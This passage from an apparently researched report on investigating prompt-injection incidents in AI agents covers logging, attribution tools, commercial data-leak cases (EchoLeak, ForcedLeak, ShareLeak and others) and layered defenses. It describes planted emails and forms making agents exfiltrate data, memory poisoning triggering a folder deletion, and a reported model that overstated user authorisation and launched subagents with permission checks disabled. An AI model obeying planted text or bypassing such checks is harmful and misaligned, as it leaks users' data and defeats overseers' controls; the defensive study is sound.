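NIST wrote these controls before language-model agents were common, so they do not mention prompts or detector scores. In August 2025, it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. The existing controls already cover several of the weaknesses described here. However, an alert for failed logging might not have caught Copilot's missing file names, because such an alert depends on the system detecting the failure, and Copilot's logging appeared to be working.

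## Reconstructing an incident from the record

Even with a complete and trustworthy log, an investigator still has to work out how an incident happened. For Emma's unwanted email, the investigator would ask what the agent did, which earlier record supplied the recipient's address, and whether Emma had asked for the email. They would also ask what else the planted text affected, since it may have entered the agent's memory or a task assigned to another agent.

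In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe the central problem as separating what an agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send email, run commands and work on a schedule. They copied a test computer's disk after each action in a series and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The table matches the investigator's questions to the records Gruber and Hilgert found.

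| Question | Where OpenClaw keeps relevant records |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Session transcripts, logs of scheduled tasks |
| Which earlier record supplied the value? | Tool results in the transcripts, memory files, uploaded files |
| Had the user asked for it? | The user's messages in the transcripts, permission settings |
| What else was affected? | Memory files, scheduled tasks, records of work given to subagents |

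The transcripts were the most informative source because they contain messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. OpenClaw keeps most of these files in the user's home directory, so an investigator has to consider whether the agent could have changed them.

The user's messages do not always show whether an action was authorised. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary audit logs record the account behind each event but do not link it to the permission a person originally gave. If Emma's agent passed work to a second agent, the mail server's log might show only the second agent's account.

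### Occurrence, citation and cause

Suppose an agent pays a bill, and the account number it used appears in a file it read earlier. An investigator could make three claims about the file, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The number appeared in the file before the payment | The file's contents and the order of events |
| The agent cited the file as its source | The agent's statement and a record of which file it refers to |
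| The file caused the agent to pay that account | Evidence of what the agent would have done without the file |

None of these claims proves the next. The number may appear in several files, and an agent can cite a file that had no effect on its decision or fail to mention the one that misled it.

### A test with saved bank transfers

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reading an agent's log distinguish occurrence from citation. They used saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank, with agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the researchers asked the agent to explain the action and list the inputs it relied on. The agent referred to each input by a short label, such as in-3, and the software kept a table linking the labels to records.

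Let a be the action under investigation and s a value that it used. E₍<a₎ is the set of external records available before the action, and ℓ(e) is the address of record e in the log. The addresses of all earlier records that contain the value are

H(s,a) = {ℓ(e) : e ∈ E₍<a₎ and s occurs in e}.

If Bₐ is the list of labels the agent gave for the action, and m(b) is the address that the table gives for label b, then

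J(s,a) = H(s,a) ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ Bₐ}.

H therefore shows that the value appeared in the records. J contains the records that hold the value and were also cited by the agent. Neither set shows what caused the action.

In one case, the agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it. The log stored the bill as act-01.result and the transfer as act-02, and the agent gave in-3 as its source for the transfer. An investigator with the complete record can proceed as follows:

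1. Search the earlier records for the account number. Only the bill contains it, so H = {act-01.result}. The bank's confirmation repeats the number, but it came from the transfer itself and is not an earlier record.
2. Look up the agent's label in the table, which gives m(in-3) = act-01.result.
3. Keep the addresses found in both steps. This gives J = {act-01.result}.

Without the table, the second step is impossible. The investigator might guess that in-3 means the bill, but the correct finding is that the evidence is insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the bill both with and without the table, but the evidence supported its answer only when it had the table; otherwise the answer was a lucky guess.

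The evidence also did not include the user's original request, so it could not show whether the user had supplied the account number. Sonnet's answers almost always reflected this, but those from the other reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, made an unsupported claim about the request in up to 10 of 64 cases.

Yun and colleagues selected 48 runs without an attack and 48 with a standard attack, regardless of whether anything had gone wrong. A fixed rule picked one action and one value from each run, which produced 64 usable cases from 13 tasks. Both models read the same evidence with and without the table, as did a simple program that searched for exact text and looked up labels.

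The table was unnecessary in 36 cases because the agent had listed no sources or because no earlier record could match. The next table shows the citation answers for the other 28.

| Reader | Label table supplied | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
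| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases, although it had correctly found every earlier record containing the value. An evaluation that only compared its answers with the complete record would have marked 22 of those claims correct. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the complete record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that the available evidence justified from 26 to 49.

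Asking a second model would not have reliably exposed the problem, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Replacing the labels with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. In a separate test on the same cases, adding the agent's explanation to the tool log did not help either model find the records that contained the value.

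The simple program answered or declined correctly every time, as expected, because it applied the same definitions the researchers used to determine the correct answers. Still, the result shows that questions about exact text and recorded labels do not need a language model. Even with the table, both models got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong.

The experiment covered one simulated bank and included no human investigators. Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so their results do not show how often real logs lack one. Exact matching also misses values that an agent has calculated or reformatted, such as one person's share of a restaurant bill.

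### From an unauthorised action to its cause

The 64 cases came from a larger set of 694 completed runs. Yun and colleagues used fixed rules about what each task authorised to classify 23 runs as incidents and 394 as non-incidents. The other 277, or 40%, remained unresolved. These runs were in a simulated bank with saved records, so unclear authorisation can prevent a finding even when the log is good.

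An unauthorised action does not prove that prompt injection occurred. Five of the 23 incidents occurred in runs where no attack text reached the agent. Only three had a recorded link between the first unauthorised action and an earlier input that qualified as a possible source.

The agent's own citations were also unreliable. In a separate series of attacks, four runs ended in incidents, all on the same bill-payment task. In all four, the agent did not cite the input carrying the attack as a source for its first unauthorised action, although it had cited that input earlier in two of the runs.

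Finding the cause of an incident means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to grant a refund and then issues it. The refund call only carried out a decision the agent had already made, so blaming that call would not explain the incident. The paper proposes changing one step, rerunning the agent from there and checking whether the outcome changes.

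Agents behave unpredictably, so one run with the suspect record and one without it are not enough. The estimated effect is the share of reruns that end in the harmful action with the record in place, minus the share without it. AgentSentry's score is a similar difference, but AgentSentry makes its comparison during a task, while an investigator has to recreate the situation afterwards.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar difference between success rates to distinguish a repair that works from a rerun that succeeds by chance. It cites a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance fixed 6.9% of them.

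Yun and colleagues tried such a comparison on the one incident that qualified for their removal test. They reran it twice with the suspect input and twice without it. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could not tell whether the input had caused the original action.

An incident is hard to recreate even with a full log. Gruber and Hilgert note that identical inputs may not leave identical traces, because the agent's next step depends on the model, the environment and the changing context. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) attributes some of this variation to server load, which affects how the server groups requests for processing and can thereby change the model's output. Recording the model's version and settings is therefore not always enough for an exact replay.

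Replay methods also need better testing. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), the developer of Causal Agent Replay tested it only on two synthetic models and did not report how often the replayed actions matched the recorded ones. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step is easier, but the best of three early methods found the right step in only about 14% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks.

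### Graphs of what depended on what

A log lists events in order, but an action may depend on something from weeks earlier and not on the event just before it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, therefore recommends turning logs into provenance graphs. The nodes are items such as tool outputs, memory entries and actions, and the edges represent dependencies between them.

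Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a graph called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's components. Its inputs are the agent's code and settings, its logs, and extra records from points where the software assembles prompts or uses model outputs. The result is a graph

B = (A, V, E, α),

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the edges and α the security information attached to them. Some nodes represent lasting components, such as tools and long-term memory. Others represent the progress of a task, including goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. The security information covers matters such as whether a source is trusted and whether the user confirmed an action.

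An audit starts from a suspicious node or edge, traces its origins and effects, and checks the path against a rule. The rule for memory poisoning, for example, requires a memory entry that came from an untrusted source and later influenced the agent's reasoning or a tool call.

In one test, an OpenClaw agent saved an attacker's instruction, disguised as a maintenance rule, in long-term memory. The instruction was to delete the agent's workspace folder. In a later session, the agent retrieved the entry and deleted the folder. The audit started from the deletion and traced the command back to the memory entry, then to the external input in the earlier session. Tracing forwards confirmed that the folder was gone. A log of the later session alone would not have shown where the memory entry came from or when the agent saved it.

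Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four staged attack scenarios with an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5. They describe the reconstructed paths but give no error rates, and every scenario contained an attack. The results therefore show that the graph can represent these incidents, but not how often it would miss a dependency or classify harmless activity as an attack.

Edges can also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. If the same unusual command appears in a memory entry and a later tool call, it is reasonable to infer an edge between them. But labelling that edge "influences" does not establish cause, because the agent might have taken the command from another source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing records and inaccurate security information can make findings incomplete or ambiguous.

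*AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs dependency graphs from ordinary chronological logs and lets users align and compare runs. Its developers demonstrated it on scientific agents and found workflow patterns that the raw logs did not show. They also note that no benchmark with known correct dependencies exists, so nobody can yet measure how accurate such graphs are.

### Recording state as it moves between steps

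A reconstructed graph will have gaps wherever the software changed or moved information without recording it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness make a record whenever information passes between the prompt, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What happens | What can go wrong |
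|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool output enters the prompt | It contains planted instructions |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Nothing enforces a written rule |
| Compaction | The harness shortens a long history | The summary omits a user's restriction |
| Memory write | The agent saves information for later | It saves false or planted content |
| Consolidation | The software merges memory entries | The merged entry loses its source |
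| Action | The agent changes something outside | It exceeds its permissions |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | It restores only part of that state |
| Delegation | The agent passes work to another agent | A mistake spreads with the assignment |

Compaction and rollback are easy to overlook because neither involves an ordinary tool call. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' restrictions. Another examined the cache where a model server keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed. After a rollback, leftover results from abandoned steps changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The text of those steps was no longer in the prompt, so an investigator could not have explained the decisions from the prompt alone.

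Each transfer record identifies the input and output, their sources and the sources' trust levels. It also contains the time, the approval in force and the results of any checks. For a rollback, it links the restored files to the state of the model server. The harness adds the records to a hash chain that the agent cannot edit.

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the method with a web page that contains a planted instruction. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops one of the user's restrictions. The agent also saves some of the page to memory, and in a later session it retrieves that entry and takes a forbidden action. The harness then restores the files but not the server's cache. An auditor can use the recorded sources to trace the forbidden action back to the memory entry, and from there to the page. The auditor can also find the lost restriction in the compaction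 record and see from the rollback record that the server did not start with a fresh cache.

They tested their software on 240 sequences of steps, half of them harmless and half containing a deliberately inserted fault, such as planted text or the reuse of an old approval. They compared the transfer records with simpler logs.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step identified |
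|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Information about sources mattered most for finding the step responsible for a fault. Without the links between incoming and outgoing information, the software found that step in 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%. It found the step in 65.0% of faulty runs without approvals and cache identifiers, and in 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons for summaries.

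These results support recording the missing fields, but they probably overstate how well the method would work on a real incident. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, and the faults occurred at the kinds of transfer the records cover. They also acknowledge that an agent may act through a route the harness does not log. The records are small, averaging 524 bytes. The fixed checks took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond per transfer, but checking whether a summary preserved the user's restrictions requires an extra model call.

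### Finding the planted passage

Once an investigator has traced an action to a long web page or a batch of reviews, the next task is to find the responsible passage. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, begin with text that someone has already identified as containing an injection. PromptLocate returns the words it considers planted, in three steps:

1. It splits each sentence where the meaning of neighbouring words changes sharply, according to their embeddings.
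2. It uses a version of the DataSentinel detector, trained to judge fragments, to find the shortest opening stretch of text that triggers an alarm. It marks the last segment of that stretch as planted, sets it aside and repeats the search until the remaining text passes.
3. It looks for planted data that accompanies the instructions, such as a false statement for the model to repeat.

The third step is necessary because a detector of instructions may overlook such data. PromptLocate uses a small language model to test whether a suspect passage fits its surroundings. Let c be the user's instruction and the clean text before the passage, d the passage, and r the text after it. The score is

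log P(r | c) − log P(r | c, d),

where P is the probability the model assigns to r. A positive score means that the passage makes the following text less likely, which suggests that it does not belong there.

On AgentDojo's tool outputs, PromptLocate found 73–96% of the planted words, depending on the setting. Of the words it marked, 86–98% were planted. Removing the marked text reduced attack success from 23–92% to 0–6%, so the missed words were usually not essential to the attack. In separate tests, locating the text took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics processor.

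Jia and colleagues also tried to identify who had written malicious product reviews. Each of 30 products had seven genuine reviews and three that together contained one attack. PromptLocate missed 2–4% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones as malicious. When the original DataSentinel checked each review separately, it missed 69–82% and wrongly flagged 19–60%. Examining reviews together helped because no single review contained the whole instruction.

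PromptLocate also performed well against eight adaptive attacks by its developers, but they assumed that someone had already noticed the injection. If PromptLocate runs only after an automatic detector flags an injection, an attacker who evades the detector also evades PromptLocate. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the detector DataSentinel, which makes this a serious limitation. PromptLocate also does not examine what the agent did, so it can show that a passage resembles an injection but not that the passage caused a particular action.

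*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the harmful output instead and ranks the passages the model received by their apparent contribution to it. The method feeds the user's instruction, the passages and the output to a model, then measures how much attention the output tokens give each passage. A passage's score averages only the five tokens that receive the most attention, because the rest mostly add noise.

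Several planted passages with the same aim can divide the model's attention, which makes each one look less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random samples of 40% of the passages and combines the scores. The table compares AttnTrace with two alternatives on long question-answering inputs, each containing five copies of a planted instruction. Each method flagged five passages, and every flagged passage counts as an alarm in the precision and recall figures.

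| Method | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 21.7 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 403.7 s |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2.2 s |

*TracLLM* (2025) describes an earlier method that measures how the output's probability changes when different passages are selected, which requires many more model runs. The poor result for citations came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But planted instructions could still lead a stronger model to name the wrong passage, just as they can mislead a judge.

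High attention to a passage does not prove that the passage caused the output, so Wang and colleagues also removed the five highest-ranked passages and ran the model again. In a test with three planted copies, this reduced attack success from 77% to 1%. An investigator cannot obtain the attention weights of a closed model such as GPT-5, so AttnTrace uses an open model as a substitute. Removing the passages identified by the substitute reduced attack success on GPT-5 from 60% to zero, although the substitute's attention cannot show what happened inside GPT-5. An investigator could apply the same removal test to a single incident if rerunning the model reproduces the original output often enough for a comparison.

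AttnTrace can also find false statements that contain no instruction, whereas PromptLocate relies on an instruction to begin its search. On three datasets with planted misinformation, 89–96% of the passages AttnTrace identified were malicious.

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) presents AttnLocate, which looks for the exact words that led to a tool call instead of ranking whole passages. A small neural network examines the agent's attention weights and marks the start and end of the text that appears to have guided the call. AttnLocate then reports that text, who supplied it, and whether the policy allows that source to direct such an action.

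Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on two benchmarks, with attacks in tool descriptions and in tool outputs. The overlap between the passage AttnLocate marked and the true passage, divided by the total text covered by either, averaged 74%. AttnLocate flagged 93% of the calls that planted text had guided and 7% of the others. The share of guided calls it flagged fell from 97% for the shortest group of inputs to 86% for the longest. AttnLocate also needs the agent's own attention weights, which ordinary logs do not contain, so an operator would have to run it during the task or recreate the call on the same model.

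## How real cases were discovered and what records they left

In six of the best-documented prompt injection cases of 2025 and 2026, security researchers caused the leak themselves while testing a product, then reported it to the product's maker. These demonstrations show how safeguards in commercial products performed, but they were not attacks on real victims.

| Case | Product | Channel | Finder | Fix | Publication |
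|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Aim Labs | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| AgentFlayer | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Email | Zenity Labs | Within two months of the report | July 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Noma | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| ShareLeak | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Web form | Capsule Security | January 2026 | April 2026 |
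| PipeLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Capsule Security | Accounts differ | April 2026 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Cato AI Labs | September to November 2026 | December 2026 |

Each product appears twice because researchers found another way to extract data after its maker had fixed the first flaw.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak and ReLeak

EchoLeak let an outsider obtain confidential data by emailing an employee. Copilot leaked the data when the employee later asked it an ordinary question. The employee did not have to click on anything, so researchers call it a "zero-click" attack. Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security and now called Cato AI Labs, discovered it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the discovery to January 2025.

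Microsoft already had a detector to keep planted instructions away from Copilot's model. Ravia (2025), the lab's head, writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that it missed the email because the text read like a message to the employee. He adds that developers lack enough realistic examples to train such detectors well. Two later safeguards, which should have removed outside links from Copilot's answer and blocked connections to unapproved sites, also failed. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, and the only visible trace could pass for a broken image.

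A company that wanted to check whether someone had used EchoLeak against it would have had little evidence to examine. Copilot's audit records mark documents and emails in which Microsoft detected an injection, but the detector missed EchoLeak, so the mark would presumably have been absent. The records should also list everything Copilot read, but in that period they sometimes left out files. The malicious email might still have been in the mailbox, but it looked like ordinary business correspondence.

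SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Neither explains how Microsoft established this or what its logs and its customers' logs contained. Microsoft could search records across its whole service, so its conclusion may be well founded, but outsiders cannot check it.

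Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention two reported changes: Copilot now removes certain links and images from incoming outside content, and customers can exclude outside messages from some of its answers. The second change means Copilot may ignore an email the user wanted it to consider.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but their timeline shows that researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before anyone published it.

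The following year, on 3 December 2026, the same lab's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Each began with an email and sent company data to an outside server by a different route. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, and quotes the lab as saying that "too little progress has been made". *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds that one of the safeguards that failed was a documented block on outgoing connections.

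Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November. Text from strangers could still enter Copilot's prompt after the EchoLeak repair, so any remaining route out could leak data. The lab knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak, but Fadilpašić (2026), in the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a "campaign" to steal data from victims. Anyone counting incidents from news reports would need to exclude cases like this one.

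### Salesforce Agentforce: ForcedLeak and PipeLeak

ForcedLeak let a stranger obtain data about a company's sales contacts by filling in its public contact form. The stranger received the data when an employee later asked the Agentforce agent to process the entry. Noma reported the vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce deployed its main fix 42 days later, according to the dates in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

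An alarm would have been unlikely because the data went to the expired domain that was still on Salesforce's trusted list. According to the O'Reilly article, this looked like legitimate traffic to every security control. A network log could have recorded the connection without giving anyone a reason to examine it.

The form did leave one useful record, because Salesforce stores each entry in the customer database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advises companies to search their stored entries for unusual instructions. The search can uncover an attempt from months earlier, even if nobody logged what the agent did, but it cannot show whether the agent followed the instructions or what data it sent. That would require a record of what the agent output and where the output went, and the O'Reilly account does not describe what Agentforce's logs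 held.

*Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of an expired domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. The restriction is design-time prevention, but it covered only web addresses.

PipeLeak used the same kind of form, and the agent sent the data out through an email tool it had permission to use. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send. The employee who had started the task saw no sign that data had left the company.

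It is unclear whether Salesforce has closed this route. VentureBeat, relying on Capsule, wrote in April 2026 that Salesforce had patched the web route but not the email route, and had issued no public advisory about PipeLeak. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the flaw as patched. Without an advisory, customers have no official dates for deciding which period of their records to search.

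Salesforce recommended that a person approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not really an agent". Capsule sells an automated check, so Paz has an interest in rejecting manual approval. However, the experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that people would soon approve such requests out of habit. Requiring approval only for emails to outside addresses would be less tiring and would have covered PipeLeak.

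### Copilot Studio: a blocked text and an ignored flag

In the AgentFlayer demonstration, Zenity emailed a customer-service agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for companies to build their own agents, and the agent replied with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that the agent was Zenity's replica of one built by the consultancy McKinsey. The test therefore exposed a weakness in the platform without breaking into McKinsey's system.

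Microsoft rated the flaw as critical and responded within two months. It did not explain the fix, but Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* concludes from further tests that Microsoft mainly used a detector to block the specific text in the demonstration. Zenity doubts that this made other agents safe. The doubt is reasonable because attackers can reword the text, and adaptive attacks have defeated most of the detectors tested against them.

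In November 2025, Capsule found a flaw called ShareLeak. Text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared documents and lists, led a Copilot Studio agent to email customer records to an outside address. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026.

ShareLeak is the only one of the six cases in which a published account describes a detector raising an alarm. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the data was still sent out. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* likewise describes controls that detected the theft but did not block it. Data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving a company, did not react because the agent sent the data by email through a permitted Outlook connection.

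This flag would have counted as a success in a benchmark of detectors, but a flag that does not stop the agent helps only if a person sees it in time or finds it later. VentureBeat does not report where Microsoft's software recorded the flag, whether it notified anyone, or what else the logs contained. The leak happened in Capsule's tests, before Microsoft patched the flaw, although the article's title might suggest that the patch failed.

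MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official record of the flaw, classifies it as command injection, an older category for software that runs data as a command. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete technical fix. A patch can block one form of the attack or one route for data to leave, but the underlying weakness remains.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the flaw as "Not Exploited". VentureBeat nevertheless advised companies to search their records from 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, to 15 January. The end date is right, but the start date is probably too late, because the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it. A company would need to search from the day it connected its agent to a form.

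Many companies may no longer have had those records when Capsule published the details on 15 April, 90 days after the patch. A company that deletes logs after 90 days would by then have had almost none from the period when the attack worked.

Paz attributes leaks like these to agents that can read private data, receive text from outsiders, and send information out. All six demonstrations depended on this combination. In at least four of them, the data left by a route the product trusted: a Microsoft service in EchoLeak, a listed domain in ForcedLeak, and an approved email tool in ShareLeak and PipeLeak. Monitoring only for forbidden destinations or unfamiliar tools would have missed all four leaks.

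### Injections that researchers found in use

Evidence about real attackers consists mostly of planted text that someone found, with no record of what happened next. According to the O'Reilly article, "production systems started getting hit" in late 2025, but its main example, ForcedLeak, is a demonstration. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with planted text. This suggests intent but does not establish that anyone lost data.

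Researchers have counted cases in three large searches. Khodayari and colleagues looked for known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 web pages. Chen and colleagues used a classifier, typical phrases and language models to collect 32,187 injections from pages that a deployed browsing agent had visited. Zhang and colleagues found text hidden from human readers in about 1% of resumes.

The browsing agent had reached these pages in actual use, so its figure confirms that deployed agents regularly encounter planted instructions. The figure cannot be turned into a rate, because Chen and colleagues built the collection to train and test detectors, not to measure how common attacks are. Since the unchanged injections rarely succeeded in their tests, many real attempts probably fail without anyone noticing.

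The resumes are the clearest case of people using hidden text to benefit themselves against a company's actual screening process, although some of the 1% may only have wanted to influence an ordinary keyword search.

All three searches would have missed any injection their methods were not designed to detect. They also covered only public pages and job applications, whereas EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and ReLeak arrived by email. Outsiders cannot search company mailboxes at that scale, so the companies that run the mail services would have to provide a comparable count for email.

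### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

Some harmful actions occur without planted text, such as the overeager actions that Anthropic recorded among its own employees' agents and the weakened safety monitoring at OpenAI. In these cases the agents misjudged what they were allowed to do.

A detector for tool outputs has nothing to find in such cases, although an action check may still stop the call. The records can look the same as those of an attack, because both show an agent using a permitted account to do something nobody had asked for. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator needs the tool outputs that the agent read before acting, as well as the final action.

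The two groups of cases were also discovered differently. Anthropic and OpenAI reported these failures themselves. Some of Anthropic's examples came from employees who were watching an agent do their work and could recognise a step they had not wanted, whereas an employee who asks Copilot a question sees only the answer.

### Who noticed

Outside researchers found all six flaws or groups of flaws in the first table. No published account credits Microsoft's or Salesforce's own monitoring with finding any of them. Users cannot easily detect these attacks either, because an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and then describe only the user's task in its final reply, as Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Will the User Ever Know?*.

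Researchers at the security company Varonis found two more leaks in Microsoft's Copilot products, described in Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) and *Reprompt*. Both attacks began when the user clicked a link, so neither is a case of text planted in a tool output. Taler writes that Reprompt could take data without a company's security controls detecting it. Including these two would bring the count to eight out of eight.

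Operators' monitoring may work more often than that count suggests, because the cases that become public are mostly failures. Security companies publish their discoveries partly to attract customers. Capsule, for example, announced its first funding on the same day as ShareLeak and PipeLeak. Office 365 for IT Pros says it is instinctively suspicious of such reports because so many are exaggerated, though it found Zenity's sobering. A company that catches an attack in its own logs has less reason to publicise it, and a detector that quietly blocks an email makes no news.

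They also come from attackers who had time to study one product and adjust their text until it worked. Fixed texts copied from elsewhere, which make up much of what Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, are easier to catch, and Microsoft's detector may stop many of them every day. To judge how well it works, outsiders would need to know how many attacks it blocked, how many the company found later by other means, and how many harmless emails it flagged. The published accounts of EchoLeak and ShareLeak contain none of these figures.

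## How the layers work together in deployed agents

EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's safeguards in a row: a detector, a filter for outside links and a block on unapproved connections. Another layer helps only if it stops attacks that the others let through, and testing it on its own does not show how often it will do so.

### Combined miss rates

Suppose an agent has a detector for tool outputs and an action check, and either can stop an attack. If the model obeys every planted instruction it reads, an attack succeeds whenever it gets past both:

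combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂′.

Here m₁ is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and m₂′ is the share of those missed attacks that the action check also misses. This second share can differ from m₂, the action check's miss rate on attacks in general.

Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test, missed 17.8% of injections. Claude Code's action check missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic data thefts. These figures come from different tests with different attacks, so multiplying them only illustrates the arithmetic. If the two layers' errors were independent, 0.178 × 0.057, or about 1%, of attacks would get past both. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the combined rate is

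m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

| How the errors overlap | Action check's misses among attacks that pass the detector | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack defeats both layers | 0% | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.2 | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| Every attack that defeats the check also defeats the detector | 32.0% | 5.7% |

In the last case, the detector adds no protection, because it catches only attacks that the action check would have stopped anyway.

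The layers are less likely to make the same errors when they use different information. An instruction in Emma's calendar that reads like office correspondence may get past a detector, but the action check can still flag the resulting email because she never asked for one. A false payment address in a contact record is likely to get past both.

Attackers who can test texts against both layers can also make the errors overlap by keeping the texts that defeat both, which raises the combined miss rate. This may be why several combined safeguards did not stop the human participants in the competition Nasr and colleagues described.

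Each layer that can block also adds its own false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, an action check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, and these errors are independent, a harmless step with one output and one call has a 1.4% chance of being interrupted. Over 50 such steps, the chance of at least one interruption is about half. If the detector only adds warnings, only the action check can interrupt the task, and the chance falls to 18%.

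A warning changes the calculation of attack success too, because the planted text still reaches the model. Let f be the share of planted instructions that the model follows without a warning, and w the share it follows despite one. If the action check misses a share m₂ of the resulting calls, then

attack success rate = [(1 − m₁)w + m₁f] × m₂.

If w equals f, warnings have no effect on the model, and even a perfect detector prevents no harm. Suppose the model follows 10% of planted instructions without a warning and 2% with one. With the miss rates above, the attack success rate is about 0.2%, compared with 0.6% without the detector. The detector prevents only about two thirds of the harm, although it catches 82% of the attacks, because the model still follows some of the instructions it has been warned about.

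These formulas assume that the agent cannot remove a layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls. It sometimes overstated what the user had authorised and, very rarely, started subagents with permission checks turned off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a subagent without permission checks has no action check, so the check's average miss rate does not apply to it.

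### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

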